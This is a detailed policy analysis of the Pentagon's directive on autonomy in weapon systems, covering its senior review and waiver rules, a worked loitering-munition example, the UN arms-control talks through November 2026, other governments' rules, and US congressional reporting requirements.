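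Any one of the three approvers can block a weapon by withholding consent. The instruction in the directive's flow chart is then not to develop or field it. A working group of officials, lawyers and test experts supports the approvers and can advise a military service on whether its weapon needs the review.

The list gives little detail on how well a weapon must perform. Reviewers must check that the weapon minimises failures, which the 2023 glossary defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The glossary adds that this does not mean eliminating risk by never attacking anything. The directive tasks the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering with overseeing work on minimum reliability thresholds, but sets none itself. How demanding the review is therefore depends a great deal on the three people who conduct it.

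### The waiver for urgent need

Both versions let the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the review. The 2012 text named the three reviewing officials together as the people who could request a waiver, so all three had to agree that the need was urgent before the Deputy Secretary considered it. The 2023 text removes this safeguard, although Scharre calls the change subtle. It lists four officials joined by "or", so any one of them can request a waiver over the objections of the others. The four are the Under Secretaries for Policy, for Research and Engineering, and for Acquisition and Sustainment, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

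The test also changed slightly, from "urgent military operational need" to "urgent military need". The older phrase had no definition either.

A waiver removes the two rounds of approval and their checklist. The weapon must still undergo testing and legal review, and its design must allow appropriate levels of human judgment. The service must still certify that operators are trained to use the weapon lawfully.

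The 2023 directive protects the legal review less clearly than the 2012 version did. The 2012 waiver clause expressly excluded the review from what could be waived. The 2023 clause has no such exclusion, but a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not reach, requires the services to review the legality of every autonomous weapon they buy or modify. A waiver can now remove the requirement that the service coordinate this review with the Pentagon's General Counsel, because that requirement appears only in the checklist and in a paragraph on weapons submitted for senior review. The General Counsel keeps a general role in "significant legal issues" and could still take part.

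A waiver leaves the standards in place but makes the service that wants the weapon the main judge of whether it meets them. The Pentagon's director of operational testing independently assesses only weapons under that office's oversight, which may not include small, cheap ones. There is a case for the clause, since troops facing a new kind of attack may not be able to wait for two rounds of approval. But a rushed weapon is also more likely to have faults that an outside reviewer would notice.

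### A worked example

Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. An operator watches its video over a radio link and picks each target. Because the enemy often jams the link, engineers add a second mode in which, once the link fails, the munition searches a preset area for people its software classifies as enemy fighters, chooses one and attacks.

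Real weapons may be close to this hypothetical one. Tan describes the V2U, a Russian munition that Ukrainian intelligence has called autonomous. It can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets where jamming blocks radio control.

The munition is semi-autonomous while its link works and autonomous once the link fails. Under the 2023 rules, a weapon with both kinds of mode needs the senior review unless an exemption applies. No exemption applies here, because the munition attacks instead of defending, its targets are people, and nobody can supervise it after the link fails. The 2012 rules lead to the same result, because their exemption for semi-autonomous weapons excluded a drone that chose new targets after losing communications. A commander could not skip the review by turning on the autonomous mode in the field, because commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon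 in a way that falls outside the exempt classes.

The Army could build and fly experimental versions first, but before formal development it would have to persuade the three officials that the design leaves enough room for human judgment. It would argue that a commander decides to launch the munition, sets the area and the time limit, and chooses whether to enable the lost-link mode. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) offers some support, because its list of ways to use autonomous functions includes engaging specific targets that the commander or operator did not know of when activating the weapon.

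The check on risk to non-targets is harder. In the American example of an enemy headquarters, the whole area is a lawful target. But a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target, and a commander cannot foresee that when drawing a boundary on a map. The reviewers would have to ask whether the software can recognise surrender and what it does when it is unsure. They might approve the munition for a trench line that civilians have left but not for a town. If the Army later wanted to use it in towns, the munition would probably need a new review, because its intended surroundings would have changed substantially.

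Before fielding, the Army would have to show test results from realistic conditions, including jamming and decoys. It would also have difficulty meeting the Pentagon's AI principles, which call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", because no operator can deactivate a munition that has lost its link. The Army might argue that a timer or an automatic abort is enough, and the three officials would decide whether it is.

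If they refused, the Army could change what the munition does when the link fails. A munition that flew back, or continued only towards a target its operator had already chosen, would be semi-autonomous and would not need senior review. The Army would still need the review if it programmed the munition to attack empty trucks instead of people, because it would still be an autonomous weapon with an offensive purpose.

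Suppose that a war begins after the first approval but before the second. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment asks for a waiver, arguing that jamming is making the existing drones useless. The Vice Chairman thinks the munition cannot reliably recognise surrender and would have refused approval, but the Vice Chairman's agreement is no longer necessary. If the Deputy Secretary grants the waiver, the Army can field the munition after finishing its own tests, legal review and training.

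The design must still allow appropriate human judgment, and the law on surrender still applies. But the Army now decides whether its own weapon meets both requirements. The directive does not require the Deputy Secretary to restrict the munition to the trench line or to order a review after the emergency, though a careful Deputy Secretary might do both. Congress would at least learn of the waiver, because the FY2026 defence act requires notification.

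### Whether any weapon has had the review

In 2019, more than six years after the first version took effect, Pentagon spokesperson Elissa Smith told Breaking Defense, "To date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". The publication presented this as a response to suspicions that secret weapons might already exist under the waiver clause.

The statement does not fully rule out that suspicion. Breaking Defense revisited it in 2023 and offered two possible explanations. Either no programme had yet had the features that trigger the review, chiefly a high degree of autonomy and the power to kill, or any programme that did had received a waiver. The statement would be true in both cases, because a weapon with a waiver is not "required to undergo" the review.

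The innocent explanation seems more likely. The exemptions cover the main autonomous weapons the United States was known to have, such as Phalanx and Aegis, and experimental weapons did not yet need approval. Breaking Defense offered no evidence of a waiver, which at that time required a joint request from three senior officials.

Scharre's commentary suggests the less reassuring possibility that a programme needed approval under the 2012 version without anybody noticing. No step in the procurement process required anyone to ask whether a weapon needed the review, and it was unclear where a programme manager should go to start one. The written record of exemptions that the 2023 version calls for should make such an oversight less likely.

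Officials later became less forthcoming. At a briefing for campaign groups in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to confirm whether any weapon had gone through the review. He said the department was "constantly having conversations" about which weapons fell under the directive, but that he could not comment on individual systems. That November, a spokeswoman would not say whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon for deployment, according to *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023).

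In its March 2026 primer, the Congressional Research Service did not give the number of reviews, and wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had such weapons or was developing them. Tan, writing in July 2026, knew of no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive fully autonomous weapon, but also knew of no official statement that it had not. Withholding the number of reviews is harder to justify than keeping a particular weapon secret, since an enemy could use details of the weapon, and the Pentagon disclosed the number of reviews in 2019, when it was zero.

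### Criticism of the wording

The most detailed critique is Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), which the campaign group wrote with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School. It mainly objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what an "appropriate level" of judgment is or who will determine it. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, noted that the 2023 text again left the term unexplained.

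According to the Congressional Research Service, the standard requires people to be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, though they do not have to control it manually. They must also determine that its use is lawful. Operators must have adequate training in the weapon's abilities and limits, and its controls must be readily understandable to them. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, the Pentagon has to test it again.

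An inspector could check most of these obligations. The critics are only partly right about who decides, because the three approving officials decide for any weapon that goes through the senior review. Their complaint that the directive sets no minimum level of human judgment is stronger. A commander who launches the hypothetical munition has decided how, when, where and why to use it, but not whom it will kill. The Research Service's account does not establish whether that is enough.

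Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic want to ban weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, as well as all autonomous weapons that target people. Either ban would cover the munition. The Pentagon's approach leaves open the possibility that such a weapon is acceptable in some places. Clearer drafting would not resolve this policy disagreement.

Several other criticisms concern changes of wording in 2023, and they vary in strength.

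The Pentagon's 2023 revision deleted several references to "control", including one to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". An official told the campaigners that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers both the mental decision and the physical act. That last deletion makes little practical difference, since the new version still requires protection against "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system".

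The 2012 directive required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected. The 2023 version requires them to provide "sufficient confidence", a phrase that Human Rights Watch counts six times in the new text. Scharre agrees that the new requirement is softer. It is also more realistic, because no test can guarantee how a complex weapon will behave in battle. But officials now have to decide how much confidence is "sufficient", as well as what level of human judgment is "appropriate".

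The 2012 directive's definition of "unintended engagement" covered force "resulting in damage" to unintended targets, while the 2023 definition covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that the Pentagon no longer has to guard against a weapon that hits its target but also harms civilians nearby. This seems mistaken, because both definitions also include unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

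The 2023 version of the directive replaces "shall" with "will", which can sound more like a prediction than an order. The Pentagon attributed the change to its style guide, which does tell writers not to use "shall".

*Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* argues, against Scharre, that dropping the word "human" before "operator" changed the core definition of an autonomous weapon. Scharre has the stronger argument as long as the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person.

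Supporters and critics largely agree that the rewrite made the path to approval clearer. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that it was meant to give project managers a green light by showing them exactly which requirements they had to satisfy. Scharre thinks it supplied the means to carry out reviews. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, objected that a clearer path to approval makes autonomous weapons easier to build.

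### The dispute over definitions in 2026

In June 2026 the White House ordered an update of the directive, which reopened an argument about its definitions. The United States had defended them in a 2024 submission to the United Nations. The definitions depend on what people rely on the machine to do, not on how sophisticated its reasoning is, so they should not become obsolete as technology improves.

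Tan, writing in July, mostly accepts that approach but thinks some terms need tightening. One is "specific target group", which marks the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon first defined the term in 2023, which Scharre called the most significant clarification in the new version. Tan tests the definition with the case of a brigade that launches a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a human selected or are now choosing targets themselves. The answer determines whether the swarm needed a senior review before anyone could field it.

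Some weapons are semi-autonomous only because their users choose to operate them that way. Anduril, an American defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can recognise and track targets by itself. According to Tan, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision to attack. The 2023 exemption depends on whether a weapon has a mode in which it is "intended" to be autonomous. If the manufacturer and the Pentagon intend no such mode, a drone with nearly all the necessary technology can avoid the senior review, and a fairly small change in software or doctrine could later make it autonomous. That change would require approval, but only if somebody recognised that it put the drone in a different category.

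The two CSIS researchers want to go further and treat the whole software "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Tan is also concerned about AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation, and accepts that individual weapons may become parts of a larger network. They therefore disagree less than the title of Tan's article suggests. Tan would have the Pentagon state where such software falls within the existing categories, while the CSIS researchers would change the definition to include it.

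The proposal would close a gap but would be hard to carry out. Developers may update targeting software every few weeks, and the directive requires a new senior review whenever the algorithms differ substantially from the approved ones. The three senior officials responsible for these reviews would not have time to examine every update closely. They would have to approve broad classes of change in advance or rely on waivers much more often.

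## International talks and other governments' rules, 2013 to 2026

Campaigners and many governments consider the Pentagon's standard too loose. They have spent more than a decade trying to put "meaningful human control", or something close to it, into a treaty. By December 2026 they had a text that describes autonomous weapons in some detail, but no treaty and no agreement to negotiate one.

### Meaningful human control

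Article 36, a small British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in an April 2013 paper on British weapons policy. The group wanted the government to commit to such control over individual attacks. That month a coalition of campaign groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. In November the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and they held their first meeting on the subject in May 2014.

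Under the American directive, a commander can make the important decisions before anyone knows which targets the weapon will meet. Control over "individual attacks" seems to require more, but how much more depends on the size of an attack. If one attack can last for days and cover a whole district, a single human decision can still apply to dozens of targets.

The researchers Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the thinking in a 2016 paper for Article 36, starting from two premises. The first is that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, doesn't have control in any real sense. The United States used nearly the same example in 2018 to argue for judgment over control. Both sides therefore reject the reflexive button press, but they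 disagree about whether good judgment beforehand is enough when nobody can intervene later.

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a more specific standard. A person would choose the target by default, but states could agree on exceptions, such as a missile defence system that fires by itself unless a crew member vetoes the shot. A ship under attack would then not have to wait for a person to choose each target, but governments would still have to negotiate the exceptions weapon by weapon.

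### What the law of war already requires

The law of war restricts autonomous weapons without mentioning them. Armed forces may attack only military targets. They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions, including calling off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. They must also spare anyone who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. These duties are customary law, so they bind even states that have not joined the treaties that contain them.

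Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 members, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new weapon they develop or buy in some or all circumstances. The British campaign group Article 36 took its name from this rule. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, though the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy.

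A legal review is a real obstacle to an obviously unlawful weapon but a weaker protection against one whose legality is doubtful, because the state that wants the weapon conducts the review. The protocol doesn't require the state to publish the result, and no international body checks the work. Reviewers also have to judge the weapon by its expected use, which is difficult if its software will change after the review.

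Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient, ThePrint reported from the March 2026 session of the talks. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired them, described the opposing view that the law places obligations on states and people, not machines, which may leave gaps in accountability. The American and Russian position has some merit, since a commander who launches a weapon remains responsible for the decision to launch. But a court usually needs proof of intent or knowledge to convict someone of a war crime. If the weapon kills civilians in a way nobody foresaw, the state may owe reparations while no individual is guilty of a crime.

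Existing law also sets no minimum level of human involvement. A state could in principle comply with every rule while using an unsupervised weapon, so long as the weapon reliably distinguished soldiers from civilians. Supporters of a treaty want to ban or at least restrict such weapons.

### The Red Cross proposal

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a formal role under the Geneva Conventions, recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict. It recommended regulating the rest by requiring human supervision and limiting their targets, how long and how widely they operate, and the situations in which forces use them. This combination of bans and regulation became known as the two-tier approach.

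The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) applied the scheme to a July 2026 draft. The draft already prohibited using autonomous weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also required the weapons to be adequately predictable and reliable, and called for tests in realistic and variable surroundings. The ICRC considered this a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations but wanted two additions.

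The ICRC supports a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, because the weapon would have to recognise civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire these weapons. The ban would apply to any weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person. Because this wording depends on what the sensors are set to detect, the ban would still allow an autonomous missile that targets tanks, even though it could kill their crews.

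The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military "by nature", such as missiles, radars, warships and tanks. The law of war also allows attacks on ordinary objects that become military through their use, location or purpose. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. A weapon programmed to attack the bus could arrive when it is carrying civilians again. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but the July draft did not.

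Both additions would affect the hypothetical Army munition described in the previous section. The version that hunts enemy fighters after losing its radio link would be illegal everywhere, even over a trench line with no civilians, where the Pentagon's reviewers might have approved it. The version that attacks trucks could target the enemy's military trucks but not vehicles the enemy had borrowed from civilians. Few sensors could reliably tell the two apart, so the restriction would push designers towards targets with a distinctive military shape or signal.

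A flat rule of this kind is easier to check than a requirement for "appropriate" judgment, but it is also blunter. Russia told a September 2026 meeting that autonomous weapons have large advantages and can reduce harm under the law of war, and the United States has made similar claims about precision. If they are right about some future weapon, the ban would prohibit it along with the harmful ones. The ICRC judges that allowing a harmful weapon is a worse mistake than banning a useful one. It has the better case for weapons that target people, since nobody has shown that software can recognise surrender in battle.

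### Consensus and the votes in New York

The convention is a framework with five protocols on particular weapons. The 1995 protocol bans blinding lasers. Supporters of a new treaty often cite it because states agreed to the ban before armies had fielded such lasers.

The convention's members decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal that every other state accepts. In *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024), Human Rights Watch blames this procedure for the lack of results and names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the powers that have exploited it. The group campaigns for a ban, but part of its complaint has independent support. In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia rejected the agenda for a session on autonomous weapons, and the delegates had to meet informally.

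A serious argument for consensus is that a rule on autonomous weapons matters most to the states that build them, and they are unlikely to obey one that others impose by majority vote. But the agreements reached by consensus are mostly weak. In 2019 members adopted eleven nonbinding guiding principles, including that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons. At the convention's previous review conference, in 2021, members failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

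Supporters of a treaty took the issue to the United Nations General Assembly, which decides by majority. Its resolutions on this subject do not bind states, but the votes record governments' positions. The table shows votes in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. They come from three reports by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

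| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| November 5, 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| November 6, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

In October 2026, 163 states voted for another resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The full Assembly votes again after the committee does, with slightly different attendance. In the Assembly, 152 states voted in favor in 2023 and 166 in 2024, according to the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

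In 2023, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the resolution, Computer Weekly reported. China, Israel, North Korea, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates abstained. The United States was in neither group. The resolution spoke of an "urgent need" to address the challenges of these weapons but did not commit anyone to a treaty, so it was fairly easy to support. American policy had hardened by November 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reported that the two countries opposed two other resolutions on military AI that month.

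The large majorities therefore overstate support for a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a campaign's count of 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. If all 98 belong to the convention, they are still most of its 128 members.

### The September 2026 text

In 2023 members of the convention gave a group of government experts three years to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let the group draft rules without deciding whether they would be binding. After each round of comments, In den Bosch revised a draft known as the rolling text. By September 2025, 42 countries considered it a good enough basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*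 (2026).

The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that together can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

The law professor Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this wording is broader than its drafters may have intended. Earlier drafts referred to components "functionally integrated" with the weapon. That excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a target, a separate program may check it, and whichever launcher is nearest may fire. Under the new wording, any of these parts might belong to an autonomous weapon because it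 is capable of contributing to an attack. States might then have to include sensors and analysis software in their legal reviews. Sari doubts In den Bosch's statement to delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one.

The September text is nearly as broad as the definition the CSIS researchers want the Pentagon to adopt, except that it excludes systems where a person actually decides on each strike, however much the software influenced that decision.

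The wording on human control changed several times.

- The draft of December 2025, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".
- The July 2026 draft required "human judgement and control", with four specific measures for putting it into practice.
- The September report requires "control and human judgment".

The last version reorders the words so that "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a Human Rights Watch statement, had asked for "human" to cover both nouns. Greece also preferred the older wording, according to a UN transcript, but accepted the change because it read the rest of the text as making clear that people exercise the control, in which case the reordering would do little harm.

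The disagreement about what control requires is more important, and the phrase leaves it unresolved. In another UN transcript, Turkey put on record that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing law and doesn't require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. A week after the report's adoption, at a meeting to prepare the review conference, Russia called human control an important element but wanted each state to choose its "specific forms and methods", according to the UN's automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The Lieber Institute noted that several states had pressed at the March session for human judgment and control throughout a weapon's life cycle.

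In den Bosch described the requirement as a means of ensuring that attacks comply with the law, which would also let a state argue that a reliable enough weapon needs very little human control. He called the outcome "a monumental result". Austria told the same meeting that it fell well below expectations, and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and had important paragraphs deleted. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said the report from the talks did not reflect all the progress of three years but was a sufficient foundation for treaty negotiations.

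### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's members meet about every five years to review it, and the meeting in Geneva from November 16 to 21 was the obvious occasion to start those negotiations. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", Deen (2026) reported in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that sought a binding protocol to the convention, according to JURIST.

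*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a supporter of a treaty, gives the fullest account of what followed. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda. During the week a clear majority still backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening the key words were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text they have not agreed on. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, but few people seemed to know what it was.

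The majority then gave up one point after another. It replaced the protocol with an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then with one that had binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

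The expert group will therefore spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument. Members will then decide whether it should be binding, which will also require consensus.

Accounts differ somewhat on who was responsible for the softer outcome. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed it mainly to Russia, while JURIST named both Russia and the United States. Løvold's details suggest that Russia made the final objections after the United States had helped to weaken the text. The United States preferred voluntary norms, so it had little need to use its own veto once Russia was using one.

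Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward", and The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) also presented it as an agreement to start work. That view is defensible when the result is compared with the previous ten years, because the experts must now produce an instrument, not just elements of one. The ICRC regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

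Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Governments that gave up on consensus have done this before, negotiating bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 outside the UN talks. The General Assembly also voted to start the negotiations that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined none of the three treaties. A treaty made this way could still stigmatise a weapon and bind allies who fight alongside these states, but it would not bind the armies most likely to field autonomous weapons soon.

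### National rules outside the United States

No treaty exists yet, so governments set most of the limits for themselves. The table applies the four questions from the opening section to five of these limits.

| Government | What does it require? | What does it exempt? | Who may waive it? | Whom must they tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate human involvement" when a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets | No listed class | No public procedure, but ministers can change the policy | No duty to tell Parliament about a particular weapon |
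| France | No "fully autonomous" lethal weapons | Lethal weapons with partial autonomy, under conditions | No public procedure | No duty to tell Parliament about a particular weapon |
| China | Human control, and an international ban on "unacceptable" weapons | Weapons that people can suspend at any time | No public procedure | No public duty |
| Russia | Human control, in a form the state chooses | Munitions, under its own definition | No public procedure | No public duty |
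| Israel | Appropriate human judgment and compliance with the law of war | No listed class | No public procedure | No public duty |

The British standard dates from a 2022 Ministry of Defence policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. Like the American standard, it depends on an undefined adjective. The ministry added a more detailed internal directive on AI in 2024. For years ministers said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. Military doctrine from 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent", which no weapon of the time could do. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a usable definition, but the government declined.

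France's promise has a similar weakness. Defence minister Florence Parly said in 2019 that France would not entrust decisions of life and death to a fully autonomous machine. In 2021 the ministry's ethics committee defined such a machine as one that can change its own rules of operation beyond a set framework and act without any assessment by human commanders. The hypothetical Army munition would not meet this definition, because it keeps to the area and target type people set for it. France could treat it as a partly autonomous weapon and permit it under conditions.

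China's definition is even narrower. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it listed five characteristics of an autonomous weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China would give up little by accepting a ban on it. China later divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, which is more useful because people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. Taken literally, that requirement would exclude a munition that keeps searching for targets after its radio link fails.

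In 2019, Russia defined an autonomous weapon as an unmanned device "other than ordnance" that carries out missions without an operator. The exception for ordnance could exclude loitering munitions, perhaps including the V2U that Russia has reportedly used in Ukraine. Israel's position is worded similarly to the American one, but Israel has published nothing comparable to Directive 3000.09. Its use of targeting software in Gaza raises separate questions about how human approval works in practice.

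None of the five has a public equivalent of the American waiver, but that doesn't make their rules stricter. The rules are either so flexible or so narrow that they would rarely stop a government from doing something, so it would rarely need a waiver. France's constitution requires the government to inform parliament within three days of sending forces abroad, and to get its approval to keep them there beyond four months, but this requirement applies to the deployment, not to the autonomy of the weapons.

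The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the most extensive law on the technology, excludes AI systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Article 2). The Act's stated reasons are that national security remains the responsibility of member states and that the law of war is a more suitable framework. If a police force later uses a military system, the Act applies to that use. The Act generally requires two people to confirm a computer's biometric match before anyone acts on it, but this requirement doesn't apply to an army that uses the same match to choose a target.

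The EU's 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, denies funding for lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over the choice and engagement of human targets. It makes an exception for early warning and defensive countermeasures. Member states can still develop the excluded weapons with their own money. The regulation is a rare binding law that uses the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control".

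### Declarations and understandings

The United States has preferred political commitments to treaties. In February 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a conference in The Hague. The declaration states that it is not legally binding. Governments that endorse it undertake, among other things, to conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems, and keep the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. More than fifty governments have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The first version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that passage when it revised the text in November 2023.

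In November 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting that agreed on this point. The statement was significant, but it did not create a procedure for checking compliance, and it covered only the decision to launch. Software that warns a president of an incoming attack could influence that decision without breaking the commitment.

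In November 2025 the UN's First Committee adopted a resolution to keep human control and oversight of nuclear weapon systems. The vote was 115 to 8, with the United States opposed, according to TRANSCEND's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*. That opposition made it harder to know how much of the Lima statement the new administration accepted, though a government can believe in the principle and still oppose a particular resolution, especially one that affects its whole command system.

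Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and that the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

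If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding is wider than the one reached in Lima, because it covers conventional weapons. It is also much vaguer. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon is involved in a military decision, so the United States and China could both say that they already comply. Without a text, neither government could show that the other had violated the understanding.

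On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Burnham was speaking of AI in general, and Britain's position on weapons remains the looser standard of context-appropriate human involvement. The G20 includes the United States, Russia and China, but it cannot make binding law.

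### What a government could drop without a vote

A government could abandon most of these commitments by announcement or by ceasing to observe them. These include the 2023 declaration, the Lima and Shenzhen understandings, the eleven guiding principles and any Manchester Compact. Ministers could abandon the British and French policies on autonomous weapons in the same way, because those policies were made by ministers. Parliament in either country could object and ultimately remove the government, but only if it noticed the change.

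The EU laws are more durable because no single government can repeal them. Repealing the ban on funding certain autonomous weapons would take a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of both the European Parliament and the member states. A government that wanted EU rules for military AI would have to go through the same process to remove the AI Act's military exclusion.

Whether a government needs the legislature's approval to leave a treaty depends on the country's constitution. The Dutch constitution requires parliament to approve a withdrawal, whereas American presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the ban on anti-personnel mines. Their parliaments approved the withdrawals, but the need for a vote forced the governments to argue for the change in public.

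Unlike the existing commitments, a binding protocol on autonomous weapons would prevent a state from withdrawing immediately. A state must give a year's notice to leave the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons or one of its protocols, and if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the war is over. The Pentagon can waive its senior review in cases of urgent need, but the United States could not set aside a protocol for that reason unless its text allowed this.

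## Congress asks to be told about waivers, 2023 to 2025

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon without asking Congress. In three successive defence acts, Congress left that power unchanged and only required the Pentagon to report on how it uses Directive 3000.09. The reports go to the "congressional defense committees", which federal law defines as the armed services and appropriations committees of the House and Senate. The two foreign affairs committees, which usually handle war powers resolutions, don't receive them.

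### A briefing on each change

The first provision, from December 2023, is a single sentence, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023). It requires the Secretary of Defense to brief the committees on any change to the directive, and the reasons for it, within 30 days after making the change. A briefing can be oral, so members who miss it may have no document to consult. The requirement did not cover the Pentagon's 2023 rewrite of the directive, which came eleven months before the law.

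The briefing requirement became more important after the White House ordered an update of the directive, due by September 3, 2026. Because the briefing follows the change, troops could work under new rules for a month before the committees hear the reasons for them.

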